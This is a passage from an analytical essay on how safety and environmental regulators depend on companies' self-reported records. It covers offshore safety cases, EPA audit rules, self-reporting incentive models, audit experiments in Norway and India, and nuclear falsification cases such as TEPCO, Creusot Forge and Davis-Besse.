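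HSE could have measured more. For *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, it had surveyed senior managers and workers, checked compliance and used outside research. A similar study soon after 2006 could have recorded how inspectors spent their time and what they found. Much of that evidence would have been hard to recover by 2019.

The companion study by Burger (2019), *Post Implementation Review of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, reports some measured costs of moving 320 installations to the new regulations between 2015 and 2018. Each needed a transitional safety case, so for older platforms the "lifetime" acceptance lasted roughly a decade before a change in the law required another submission. Duty holders spent about £43 million on the move, or £134,000 per installation, while the regulator charged about £2.6 million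 for its assessments, or £8,000 each. The low charge may mean the specialists looked mainly at what was new. If the costs of a periodic resubmission divide in the same way, ending it relieves the company of much more work than the regulator.

### Long safety cases and worn equipment

One of HSE's aims was to make the safety case a document that people on the platform would use. In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, safety consultants Thompson and Taylor (2018) argue that most of the workforce do not use it. They describe safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages, written for the regulator's specialists. The section on the management system can exceed 100 pages. Some other required details, such as washing facilities and lavatories, have little to do with explosions.

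Thompson and Taylor blame the regulator's requirements more than the end of resubmission. The number of regulations grew from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015, and each HSE specialist wants a single document with enough detail to judge their own subject. The electrical specialist, for example, may want the load analysis and details of the emergency generators. Thompson and Taylor would keep the regime but shorten the safety case, focus it on the equipment that prevents major accidents, and link it to other records. They don't suggest going back to three-yearly updates, which would probably make the paperwork worse.

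Their paper contains no survey or accident data. They are also wrong that after acceptance the regulator can comment only on material changes and on failures to follow the case, since HSE can order a review or a revision whenever it sees a need. But Burger supports their complaint about length, having found a general feeling in the workshops and interviews that safety cases were still growing and becoming less usable. Length matters in a regime that relies on updates, because an engineer who changes a pump is less likely to notice that a calculation on page 600 needs revising. The crew may also not know the procedures in the safety case, even though the duty holder commits an offence if it doesn't follow them.

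The best evidence on the platforms' condition comes from HSE inspections. In Key Programme 3, which ran from 2004 to 2007, inspectors visited nearly 100 installations, about 40 per cent of those in British waters, to see how well duty holders maintained safety-critical equipment. They found that maintenance varied widely, even among platforms run by the same company. Some equipment was in poor condition, and senior managers often made too little use of the information they had about its state.

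These findings support HSE's reason for the change better than anything in the 2020 review. The 2005 regulations took effect halfway through the programme, so the older platforms had already been through several rounds of three-yearly resubmission. HSE's specialists had accepted safety cases for platforms whose equipment was wearing out, and only a campaign of inspections showed how widespread the problem was. However, the findings also count against relying on duty holders' records, since many companies did not clearly understand the state of their own maintenance. HSE was also able to run such a large programme while the old rules were still in force, so it did not need to end resubmission first.

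In the early 2010s, Key Programme 4 examined how duty holders managed ageing on platforms that were nearing or had passed the end of their planned lives. Its main advice to companies was to look further ahead, because they tended to concentrate on the present condition of their equipment. A good five-yearly review should already have made them look ahead. Both programmes examined one subject across many platforms, as the NRC does with reactors, so neither judged whether each platform as a whole was still safe enough.

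### Independent competent persons

Between HSE's visits, specialists whom the regulations call independent and competent persons do much of the physical checking. The duty holder first lists the platform's safety-critical elements. These are the parts, including computer programs, whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent one or limit its effects. The duty holder invites an independent person to comment on the list, then involves that person in drawing up a written verification scheme. It must also record any reservations the person has about the list or the scheme.

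Under the scheme, independent persons examine the equipment, test it where appropriate, and check design documents, certificates and work in progress. They must establish that the equipment is suitable and remains in good repair. They report to the duty holder, which must take appropriate action and keep records. The scheme continues for as long as the installation exists, without any five-yearly interval. After Deepwater Horizon, the British industry's trade association told Parliament that such verification made a similar disaster less likely in British waters.

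The regulations define independence by the verifier's role. Verifiers must not examine anything they have been responsible for if that responsibility might compromise their objectivity, and they must be sufficiently separate from the managers responsible for it. They don't have to work for another company, and the definition doesn't prevent the duty holder from choosing and paying them. Experiments with auditors in other industries suggest that such arrangements can influence what an auditor reports.

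Verification partly meets the premise that somebody checks enough of the licensee's reports against the installation itself. An independent person can start the emergency generator and measure its output. But verifiers work largely from performance standards that the duty holder has set. A generator that delivers the 1,000 kilowatts its standard requires will pass, even if a newer design rule would require more spare capacity. Verifiers also check listed elements one at a time, so they may not notice when parts that are adequate individually work poorly together.

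Australia's offshore safety regulations of 2009 required the operator to submit a revised safety case at least every five years, which the regulator could accept or reject. A rejection left the previous safety case in force, though the regulator had a separate power to withdraw its acceptance. The Australian system therefore differed less from the British one than "resubmission" suggests, because permission didn't expire automatically. Its main advantage was that the regulator had to assess the whole document and make a decision even if it had no prior suspicion about the platform. In year 10, the Australian regulator would give a second opinion on the generator, while the British regulator would get only a summary.

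### Chemical sites in Britain

The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) cover large British chemical sites. The operator of a site with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must send a safety report to the competent authority, in which HSE works with an environmental regulator. The authority examines the report and tells the operator its conclusions, but it doesn't formally accept the report the way HSE accepts an offshore safety case. If the operator's measures for preventing major accidents are seriously deficient, the authority must prohibit the site from operating.

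The operator must review the report at least every five years, and sooner if the site changes significantly or new technical knowledge requires it. The operator sends the authority the text of any revised parts. This can give the authority more to read than an offshore summary does, but the amount depends on what the operator decides to revise. If the operator wrongly decides that nothing needs revising, the authority receives no new analysis to examine.

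### Self-certification and third-party audits in the United States

American chemical regulation relies even more on companies' own statements. Under the Risk Management Program of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a facility with more than a threshold quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances must write a plan for preventing accidental releases and file it with the agency. A company official certifies that the plan is true, accurate and complete, and the company must update it at least every five years. Facilities in the programme's two more demanding tiers must also audit their own compliance every three years and certify that they did. EPA can inspect a facility, but doesn't approve the plan before operations begin or continue. The programme covers roughly 12,000 facilities, according to Minovi (2026), who criticises the agency's latest plans for it in *EPA, “Common Sense”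 is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*.

For almost a decade, successive administrations have disagreed about whether outsiders should do some of these audits. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, EPA adopted a third-party audit requirement in 2017, under President Obama, but gave companies until 2021 or 2022 to comply with the main new provisions. The Trump administration rescinded the requirement in 2019, before any company had to comply. The Biden administration restored it in March 2024 for facilities that had had a reportable accident, and gave them until 10 May 2027 to comply.

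EPA proposed changing the requirement again in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, published on 24 February 2026. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) describes two options. EPA could rescind the third-party audits, or it could require them only at facilities with two reportable accidents in five years, loosen some of the rules on auditors' independence, and end the requirement after ten years. The comment period has closed and a final rule should follow later in 2026, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (August 2026). The 2024 requirement and its May 2027 deadline stand unless EPA completes the change.

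EPA's main evidence is that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, as Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* reports. This 45 per cent fall happened under self-certification, which is a reasonable argument against assuming that self-certification has failed. The fall is little evidence for or against third-party audits, however, because the general requirement for them never took effect. The count also depends on companies reporting their own accidents. EPA plans to keep using third-party audits in its settlements with companies that have broken the rules, so it evidently thinks outside auditors are sometimes worth having.

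A two-accident threshold would cover far fewer facilities than a one-accident threshold. At 81 accidents a year, the 12,000 facilities would have about 400 in five years. If accidents occurred at random across facilities, almost 400 facilities would have at least one, but only about seven would have two. Accidents probably cluster at large or badly run sites, which would raise the second figure considerably. Even so, EPA's narrower option would leave nearly every company auditing itself, including most of those that had recently had an accident.

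A less noticed part of the proposal bears more directly on the need to judge a whole plant against current knowledge. EPA's 2024 rule required companies to check, in their regular hazard analyses, for safety gaps between the engineering codes used to build a plant and the current versions. It also required many refineries and chemical plants to consider safer technology for existing processes. EPA now proposes to drop the check for gaps and to require the technology analysis only for new processes, because it considers the design stage the best time for that analysis. A company with a plant built to a 1985 code could then file accurate plans and pass every audit, whether its own or a third party's, without ever comparing the plant with the current code.

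## When reporting truthfully is in a licensee's interest

All of these arrangements depend on licensees reporting their own faults, even though a report may lead to a fine and an expensive repair. A heavier penalty for concealment gives them a reason to report only if they think the regulator might discover the fault. Economists have worked out how likely discovery has to be. Experiments in Norway and India have compared what companies and their auditors report with what independent inspectors find.

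### What self-reporting saves the regulator

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to an existing model of law enforcement. In the model, the authority examines each company with probability p and imposes a fine s if it finds a violation. A company that reports its own violation pays a smaller fine r for certain, and the authority doesn't examine it. A company that cares only about its average cost reports whenever r is no more than p × s.

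Suppose 20 out of 100 plants have broken a rule, the regulator inspects a quarter of all plants, and the fine is $10 million. Breaking the rule then costs a company $2.5 million on average. If the regulator sets the fine for violators who report themselves at $2.5 million, companies have as much reason to obey the rule as before. But the 20 violators now report, and the regulator inspects a quarter of the other 80 plants, making 20 inspections instead of 25. Companies that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a $10 million fine. In a 1993 paper on self-reporting when pollution varies by chance, Arun Malik independently found that regulators could save on audits this way.

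The saving is fairly small. The regulator avoids only the inspections it would have made of plants that confess, an average of half an inspection if just two plants had broken the rule. It must still examine a quarter of the plants that report nothing, because if it examined fewer, p would fall and violators would stop reporting. It also has to process reports and collect fines from all 20 violators, instead of the five or so it would have caught. For trivial offences such as illegal left turns, Kaplow and Shavell doubt that the saving is worth the paperwork.

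A company might also report a small violation to avoid an examination that would uncover a large one. In Kaplow and Shavell's second model, the regulator prevents this by examining companies more often the less they admit. If a company pays $2 million for reporting a serious violation, $500,000 for reporting a minor one and $10 million in total if the regulator catches it lying, the regulator has to examine 20 per cent of the companies that report nothing and about 16 per cent of those that report a minor violation. In theory it need not examine companies that report serious violations, though a safety regulator would want to check that they had made the repair.

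### Adding the cost of repair

Companies in this model pay only fines, whereas a nuclear licensee that reports a fault usually has to repair it too, often at much greater cost. Let r be the penalty after reporting, c the cost of the repair, p the chance that the regulator finds a concealed fault, and F the penalty for concealment. Reporting costs r + c. Concealment costs nothing if the fault stays hidden and F + c if the regulator finds it, which averages p(F + c). With the repair added to Kaplow and Shavell's condition, reporting is in the licensee's interest if

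r + c ≤ p(F + c)

Legislators set F, for nuclear licensees and AI developers alike, but inspectors largely determine p.

Suppose the licensee of the invented plant discovers that the cables from its emergency generator have decayed. New cables cost $2 million, and the penalty is $0.1 million for a reported fault and $10 million for a concealed one. Reporting therefore costs $2.1 million. If the licensee conceals the fault and the regulator finds it, the penalty and the new cables cost $12 million. The average cost of concealment is p × $12 million, where p is the chance of discovery, so reporting is cheaper only if p is above 17.5 per cent. If p is 25 per cent, concealment costs $3 million on average and the licensee reports, but if p is 15 per cent, it costs $1.8 million and the licensee conceals the fault.

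| Change to the example | Lowest p at which reporting pays |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5% |
| Regulator waives the penalty for reporting | 16.7% |
| Penalty for concealment doubles to $20 million | 9.5% |
| Repair cost doubles to $4 million | 29.3% |
| Repair costs nothing | 1% |

The repair cost matters much more here than the penalty for reporting. At a 15 per cent chance of discovery, a complete amnesty would not be enough to persuade the licensee to report, and the regulator would also have to pay it $200,000. Raising the penalty for concealment to $12 million would also persuade it. But if the chance of discovery were only 1 per cent, the penalty would have to be $208 million, which is more than many chemical companies could pay. Licensees have most reason to conceal the faults that cost most to repair, such as a generator too small for its load.

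A licensee decides whether to report using its own estimate of p, and Kaplow and Shavell point out that people sometimes know from their circumstances that the authority is unlikely to catch them. Suppose the regulator finds a quarter of concealed faults on average. Engineers who know that decayed cables run behind a sealed wall may put the chance of the regulator finding this fault at 5 per cent, so the licensee would conceal the kind of fault that inspectors are worst at finding. A licensee may also underestimate p, or not realise that it has broken a rule.

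### What the condition leaves out

Licensees consider more than fines and repair bills. Reporting a fault may damage a company's reputation, although a cover-up that becomes public usually damages it more. Some engineers will report a fault out of conscience, whatever the consequences for the company. An employee who might go to the regulator raises p without any inspection. Personal liability also matters, because the officer who signs a false certificate may face prosecution while the shareholders keep the savings. A manager might worry more about a short prison sentence than about a $10 million fine on the company. Angelucci and Han model corporate crime with separate penalties for the company and its employees.

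The condition also leaves out the cost of an accident. Suppose the decayed cables create a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that would cost the company $1 billion. Leaving them in place then costs another $1 million on average. That brings the total to $2.8 million when p is 15 per cent, which makes replacing them worthwhile.

However, the licensee could replace the cables without telling anyone. It would avoid the $0.1 million penalty but risk paying $10 million if the regulator later learned of the old fault. Since it pays for the repair either way, reporting costs no more than staying silent if r ≤ pF, which is Kaplow and Shavell's original condition. Here, that requires only a 1 per cent chance of discovery, but the chance may be lower once a contractor has taken the old cables away. A quiet repair protects this plant but doesn't warn the owners of similar plants that their own cables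 may be decaying.

### Licensees that don't look for faults

A licensee that honestly reports every fault it finds, as it must, can still have a good financial reason not to look for faults. Suppose testing the generator cables is optional. If an inspector finds decay that the licensee didn't know about, the penalty is $1 million, which is lower than the penalty for concealment because ignorance is less blameworthy. With a 25 per cent chance of discovery, an untested, decayed cable costs the licensee $750,000 on average, whereas finding and reporting the decay costs $2.1 million.

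A heavier penalty for concealment doesn't help, because the licensee has concealed nothing. The regulator could instead raise the penalty for ignorance, but in this example it would have to reach $6.4 million, and licensees that had looked carefully and missed the fault would also have to pay it.

A better solution is to make the test compulsory. The ten-yearly nuclear review and the five-yearly review on British platforms have this advantage over a simple duty to report changes, because they oblige the licensee to look for problems whether or not it suspects any. A licensee can still do the review badly, but it can no longer avoid liability just by leaving the cables untested.

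### Leniency and audit privileges

Regulators can also encourage companies to look for faults by being more lenient when they disclose them. EPA's Audit Policy allows the agency to reduce or waive certain penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to continued self-regulation, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*. This should work well for faults that are cheap to correct, such as missing paperwork. Leniency adds little incentive to look for the decayed cables, because waiving the penalty lowers the cost of finding and reporting them only from $2.1 million to $2 million. It can also weaken deterrence. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the penalty for reporting has to equal the average penalty for staying silent, because anything lower makes it cheaper to break the rule.

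An audit privilege goes further by preventing regulators or courts from using a company's internal audit against it. Engineers can write frankly about a plant's weaknesses without supplying evidence for a prosecution. But the privilege may keep that evidence from people injured in an accident. Without conditions, it would also let a company commission an audit, learn from it that its cables have decayed, do nothing, and keep the audit secret. Legislators can limit the privilege to companies that promptly disclose and repair what they find, but the cost of repairs discourages those companies from looking, as before.

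### Self-audits and inspections in Norway

The Norwegian environmental agency tested self-reporting on companies that imported goods from Asia, such as electronics and toys, that were likely to contain hazardous substances. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012) analyses 534 audits in a population of 1,975 companies. The agency randomly assigned companies to audit themselves or receive a visit. In the 420 self-audits, the company filled in a form and posted it to the agency, while in the 114 on-site audits an official filled in the same form during the visit.

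The agency found at least one violation in 54 per cent of the on-site audits but only 30 per cent of the self-audits. Because the assignment was random, violations should have been about equally common in both groups, so the self-audits missed around 44 per cent of the violators that on-site audits would have caught. (Telle writes that self-audits found violations in "80 percent fewer" firms, but by his figures on-site audits found them in 80 per cent more.) Telle acknowledges that some companies may have misunderstood the rules rather than hidden violations. The agency didn't record how serious each violation was, so the self-audits may have missed mostly minor ones.

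The agency also sent letters to some randomly chosen companies, warning that it would carry out many more audits. The letters had no measurable effect on compliance, but the audits did. Of the companies audited the previous year, 26 per cent had violations, compared with 41 per cent of the others. A visit reduced the next year's violation rate by 28 percentage points and a self-audit by 12, so self-audits seem to have helped even though many companies filled in the form wrongly.

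Telle suspects that the letters failed because the agency normally responds to a first violation with a warning. The penalty F in the reporting condition is then close to zero. Waiting is cheaper unless discovery is certain, because a company that reports is sure to pay for the repair, while one that waits pays only if an inspector comes. Telle adds that this policy gives companies an incentive to stay uninformed about the rules and to cooperate only after an inspector has found a violation. The agency can, however, refer deliberate falsification for prosecution.

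### Who pays the auditor

Telle suggests that regulators could have consultants or accountants check self-audits, which would cost the agency less than visiting every company. But companies usually choose and pay these checkers themselves, as duty holders do with the verifiers on British offshore platforms. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India.

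Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit an annual audit by an outside firm, whose staff visit three times a year to measure emissions. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

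The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, it changed the system at about half of them, chosen at random. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

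At the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, but 59 per cent did when engineers repeated the measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit, often putting them just below it. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the scheme.

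The plants then reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Plants had reason to take an honest report seriously, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. If the fee were too low, even an honest auditor couldn't afford the laboratory tests. A regulator that wanted similar results from offshore verifiers would probably have to assign them, fund them properly and repeat some of their tests.

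### American companies that disclosed violations

Regulators have to decide whether to trust companies more after they voluntarily report violations. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that American companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted their attention to other companies, and Toffel and Short think the improvement justified this.

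In a 2008 version of the paper, Toffel and Short found that abnormal events releasing toxic pollution became rarer on average at plants that had committed to self-policing. They found strong evidence of this at plants with clean compliance records but none at plants with worse records. A regulator that relaxed inspections for every company that disclosed would therefore relax them at some plants that hadn't improved.

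Unlike the companies in the Norwegian and Indian experiments, these companies chose whether to disclose, so the ones that improved may already have intended to. Disclosure may therefore be a useful sign that a company is well run without causing it to improve. It would become a less reliable sign if companies learned that reporting a trivial violation brought fewer inspections. Short told Stanford Social Innovation Review that watching companies works better than warning them, which fits the Norwegian results.

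### From pollution to rare accidents

An engineer can measure a factory's waste water and compare the result with what an auditor reported ten days earlier. Some nuclear safety claims, such as the output of an emergency generator, can also be checked by measurement, so the Gujarat results probably apply to them quite well. The results apply less well to a licensee's estimate of how high the next flood will be, because nobody can check it with a second measurement.

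The companies in these studies also faced much less scrutiny than a nuclear licensee. Gujarat's regulator oversaw about 20,000 plants, and the Norwegian agency had hardly enforced its rules on imported goods before 2007. A reactor operator also stands to lose the whole plant in a severe accident, whereas a polluting factory can often keep making money. Both differences suggest that false reporting is less common at nuclear plants than among Gujarat's auditors or Norway's importers.

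Better inspection may also have less effect at nuclear plants. Telle cites a 1989 study by Jonathan Feinstein that detected no improvement at American nuclear plants after NRC safety inspections. But the study wasn't a randomised experiment, and inspectors may visit a plant because they expect trouble there, which would make their visits look less effective than they are.

Severe accidents are too rare for researchers to measure the effect of honest reporting by counting them. If each of the 94 American reactors had a one in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year, the country would have about one a century, so a two-year experiment couldn't show whether more honest reports had halved the risk. Researchers would have to count concealed faults, as the Gujarat researchers counted false readings, and then judge how dangerous those faults were.

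An 80 per cent fall in false reports is also worth less when a single fault can cause a disaster. Factories that reduce their emissions make the air cleaner even if other auditors are still lying. At a nuclear plant, one of the remaining false reports could conceal the fault that causes an accident. Licensees have most reason to conceal faults that are expensive to repair and hard for inspectors to find.

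## Four ways a licensee's record can mislead the regulator

Concealment is only one reason a regulator may have the wrong picture of a plant. Suppose the invented plant's emergency generator has a capacity of 1,000 kilowatts and carries a load of 950. The licensee could falsify the log by recording the load as 850. It could answer the regulator's question incompletely, saying that the generator passed its last test but not that the test ran at half load. It could leave an outdated load of 800 kilowatts in the safety report long after fitting bigger pumps. Or it could correctly report 950 and never compare that figure with the newer standard. All four problems have occurred at real plants, and regulators usually learned of them late.

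### False records at Tokyo Electric and Creusot Forge

In August 2002, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency published 29 cases in which Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) might have falsified inspection records. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)* describes the 16 in which the company admitted improper conduct. Nine concerned the core shroud, a steel cylinder that surrounds the fuel and directs water past it. Inspections by the contractor, General Electric, found cracks or signs of cracks. These findings usually appeared in an English-language report but not in the Japanese version, and TEPCO kept most of them from the ministry that regulated it. At one Fukushima Daiichi reactor, workers clamped a cracked spray pipe in 1993 and painted the clamps black to hide them. TEPCO reported that crack in 1999, with a false date of discovery.

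The ministry had a chance to uncover the practice in 1998, when it sent inspectors to the plant after an anonymous tip about cracks in another reactor's shroud. TEPCO deleted mentions of the cracks from its report and asked for the same deletion in the English version. It also used a metal plate to hide cracks in the old shroud from the inspectors.

A former GE engineer gave the ministry a second tip in July 2000. NISA took over the case in 2001 but did not publish it until two years after the tip. TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* lists the letters and meetings in between. According to Nuclear Engineering International, officials did not ask GE about the allegations until October 2001, although GE still had copies of inspection documents that TEPCO had destroyed. The agency also disclosed the informant's name, The Japan Times reported in *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). That is unlikely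 to have encouraged others to come forward.

In its preliminary findings, NISA faulted TEPCO in 15 of the 29 cases and attributed the rest to technical disagreements between TEPCO and GE. It saw no serious threat to safety in any of the 29. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese campaign group, objected in *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* that this assessment used TEPCO's own calculations. The first inquiry had evidently missed a great deal. When the ministry later ordered another search of the company's files, TEPCO found that it had falsified technical data on nearly 200 occasions between 1977 and 2002, according to Dawn.

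If TEPCO had been under a duty to update its record, it could have falsified the updates too. In October 2001, the ministry asked TEPCO for its plans for inspecting shrouds, and in its replies for three reactors TEPCO omitted signs of cracks that it had already detected. The 1998 inspection failed because the company knew what the inspectors wanted to see and had time to prepare. A comprehensive review based on the Japanese reports would also have failed. The best check was to compare those reports with GE's own records, which TEPCO could ask GE to alter but could not destroy.

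The files at Creusot Forge in Burgundy misled plant owners as well as the regulator. The forge makes large steel parts for reactors, and its manufacturing files record how workers made each part and how it performed in tests. In 2014, weak spots were found in the steel of a new reactor vessel at Flamanville. France's nuclear regulator, ASN, asked for a review of quality at the forge, which belonged to the French company Areva. Areva's first review went back only to 2010. ASN considered it superficial and asked Areva to go back to at least 2004, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

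The longer review found irregular paperwork, including altered or missing test results, for about 400 parts made since 1965, according to World Nuclear News' *Shortcomings identified in Le Creusot quality checks*. About 50 of the parts were still in service in France, Power Magazine reported. Early investigations in 2016 identified 89 irregularities affecting working reactors run by the French utility EDF. ASN then asked EDF to extend the review to every part from the forge, which would take until the end of 2018. Areva was reviewing 6,000 files, De Clercq reported, and the outside auditor Apave could not reach an overall conclusion about the forge's pre-2010 work.

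Some of these records had therefore been unreliable for about half a century. France reassesses its reactors every ten years, and the older ones had been through two or three reviews without anyone noticing. Engineers reviewing a steam generator normally calculate its remaining strength from the properties in the manufacturing file, so they would repeat any error in the file. An inspector at the plant would do little better, because measuring the toughness of a finished forging requires cutting a piece out of it. A duty to update the records would not have helped either, because nobody had changed the parts. The discovery began when defects in the metal at Flamanville gave ASN a reason to question the paperwork for other parts.

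According to De Clercq, French and foreign regulators said that the irregularities posed no safety risk. But ASN suspended the test certificate of one steam generator, so its reactor had to stay shut. In *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant*, ASN called the practices unacceptable whatever their effect on safety.

### An incomplete answer at Davis-Besse

In August 2001, the NRC asked operators of pressurised-water reactors about the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel, because several plants had found cracks in theirs. Operators that wanted to run beyond the end of the year without a new inspection had to justify the delay. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, cited its earlier inspections. It did not make clear that dried boric acid, left behind by leaking cooling water, had hidden much of the lid during them.

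NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the reactor by 31 December but accepted the company's case for running it until 16 February 2002. In March, workers repairing a nozzle found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only the vessel's thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for several years. FirstEnergy had sent its first reply about six months before the discovery.

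The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005. In January 2006, the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that the government could prove FirstEnergy employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC.

The regular update of the safety report would not have revealed the deposits, because it covers modifications and nobody had modified the lid. A ten-yearly review examines the condition of equipment, but the acid did its damage in less than ten years. An inspection during the refuelling outage in spring 2000 would have been the best opportunity, because plant staff were then photographing rust-coloured deposits on the lid. An NRC inspector who had seen the lid or the photographs would have had good reason to doubt the company's answers the following year. The NRC asked the right question, and the inspection that followed uncovered the hole. The NRC's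 mistake was to rely on the company's answers for several months when it could have asked for the photographs.

### Millstone and the unread updates

At Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut, staff refuelling the reactor moved more of its core into the spent fuel pool than the safety report and a related licence amendment allowed for. Fuel just removed from a reactor gives off a lot of heat, so the pool's cooling system might have had to remove more heat than anyone had calculated.

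The licensee, Northeast Utilities, reported this itself in October 1993. NRC inspectors followed it up from April 1994, but the matter became prominent only after a petition in August 1995 asked the agency to refuse a licence change that would allow full-core unloading as normal practice. In December 1995, more than two years after its first report, the company told the NRC how many times it had refuelled in ways that didn't match its documents.

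The NRC's chairman asked the staff whether better oversight could have revealed the problem sooner. Thompson (1997), the agency's acting head of operations, sent the commissioners the staff's findings. *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* explained that the original safety report contained errors and omissions, and that the company's procedures would not have kept it accurate even if followed exactly. The NRC's oversight had not made up for this. Its staff generally didn't review licensees' reports of plant changes. Licensees had been required to update their safety reports since 1980, but the NRC did not systematically review the updates, and sending them in achieved little if nobody compared them with the plant. The NRC's inspector general had also raised concerns about its reliance on information from licensees.

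In 1992, the NRC's staff reported that updates contained much less detail than the analyses licensees had sent to the agency, and usually omitted new parts of the licensing basis. Licensees had also made many commitments in letters, and no formal procedure covered changes to them. The NRC had difficulty retrieving old commitments because it moved records more than four years old into storage and its document system was hard to use.

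Early in 1996, the NRC had its inspectors compare parts of the safety reports with the plants. Within three months they found hundreds of discrepancies. Most mattered little for safety, but several led to serious enforcement action, and a special team found significant problems at Northeast Utilities' plants. One trivial mismatch involved shift lengths. After Three Mile Island, certain licences limited control room operators to eight-hour shifts. When much of the industry moved to twelve-hour shifts, a few plants neglected to have the condition changed, so their operators breached the licence by working the new standard shift.

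Inspectors can therefore detect this failure quickly if they read the safety report first. The NRC also began a series of design inspections, budgeting $4.5 million a year for twelve, or $375,000 each. A ten-yearly review would probably have caught the mismatch too, since it covers the safety documents, but the mismatch could have lasted for years before the next review. The NRC had planned to assess every plant's performance in depth about every four years, but because of the demands of other inspections, it limited these assessments to plants it was already concerned about.

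Thompson warned the commissioners that new rules to put the old documents in order might not pass the backfit rule's cost test. Correcting a safety report rarely prevents an accident by itself, so it is hard to show a substantial increase in protection. The correction helps later, when an engineer uses the report to decide whether the next change is safe.

### Fukushima's tsunami estimates

At Fukushima Daiichi, the official tsunami estimate was far too low. In the 1960s the plant's designers allowed for a 3.1-metre tsunami. The main buildings of the four oldest reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO raised the estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009, and adapted its seawater pumps accordingly.

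In July 2002, a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none was on record. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used that warning to calculate that a tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi plant could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumption behind the figure and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method. TEPCO told the regulator, NISA, about the estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the site and knocked out most of its emergency power, and three reactor cores melted.

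NISA might not have acted even if TEPCO had disclosed the higher estimate earlier. In 2009, TEPCO had already given it a lower estimate of between eight and nine metres, based on a tsunami in the year 869. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that both TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power.

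An update duty that covered only changes to the plant would not have revealed the estimate, because the plant had not changed. Inspectors would have found that the pumps matched the documents. A comprehensive review against current knowledge was the most likely to reveal it, but NISA's reviews were either incomplete or too slow. In 2006, NISA told power companies to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis. By March 2011, TEPCO had still not submitted its final report for Fukushima Daiichi. In February 2011, NISA allowed the oldest reactor to run for up to ten more years after a review that focused on ageing, much as an American licence renewal does.

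People still dispute whether the 15.7-metre estimate counted as current knowledge. Japanese courts acquitted three former TEPCO executives of professional negligence, partly because the judges doubted that the 2002 warning was reliable enough to require the executives to stop the plant. But a regulator can demand precautions on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs. A full hazard review with a firm deadline would have made TEPCO explain its doubts to NISA in 2008 or 2009, and made NISA accept or reject them.

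### False data inside a full review at Hamaoka

After the Fukushima accident, Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) and required reactors to pass a full review against stricter standards before restarting. This requirement is very close to comprehensive reapproval. Chubu Electric applied for reviews of two reactors at its Hamaoka plant in 2014 and 2015. The plant lies in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, so the reviews depended heavily on the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant has to withstand.

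Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average. According to CNIC's *Data Fabrication Found in Formulating the Basic Earthquake Ground Motion* (2026), before 2018 the company instead produced several groups of 20 waves, each with its own representative wave, and picked the representative it wanted. Later, it started with a wave that was not close to the average and selected 19 others that made it look average. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Chubu had a contractor choose favourable results from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

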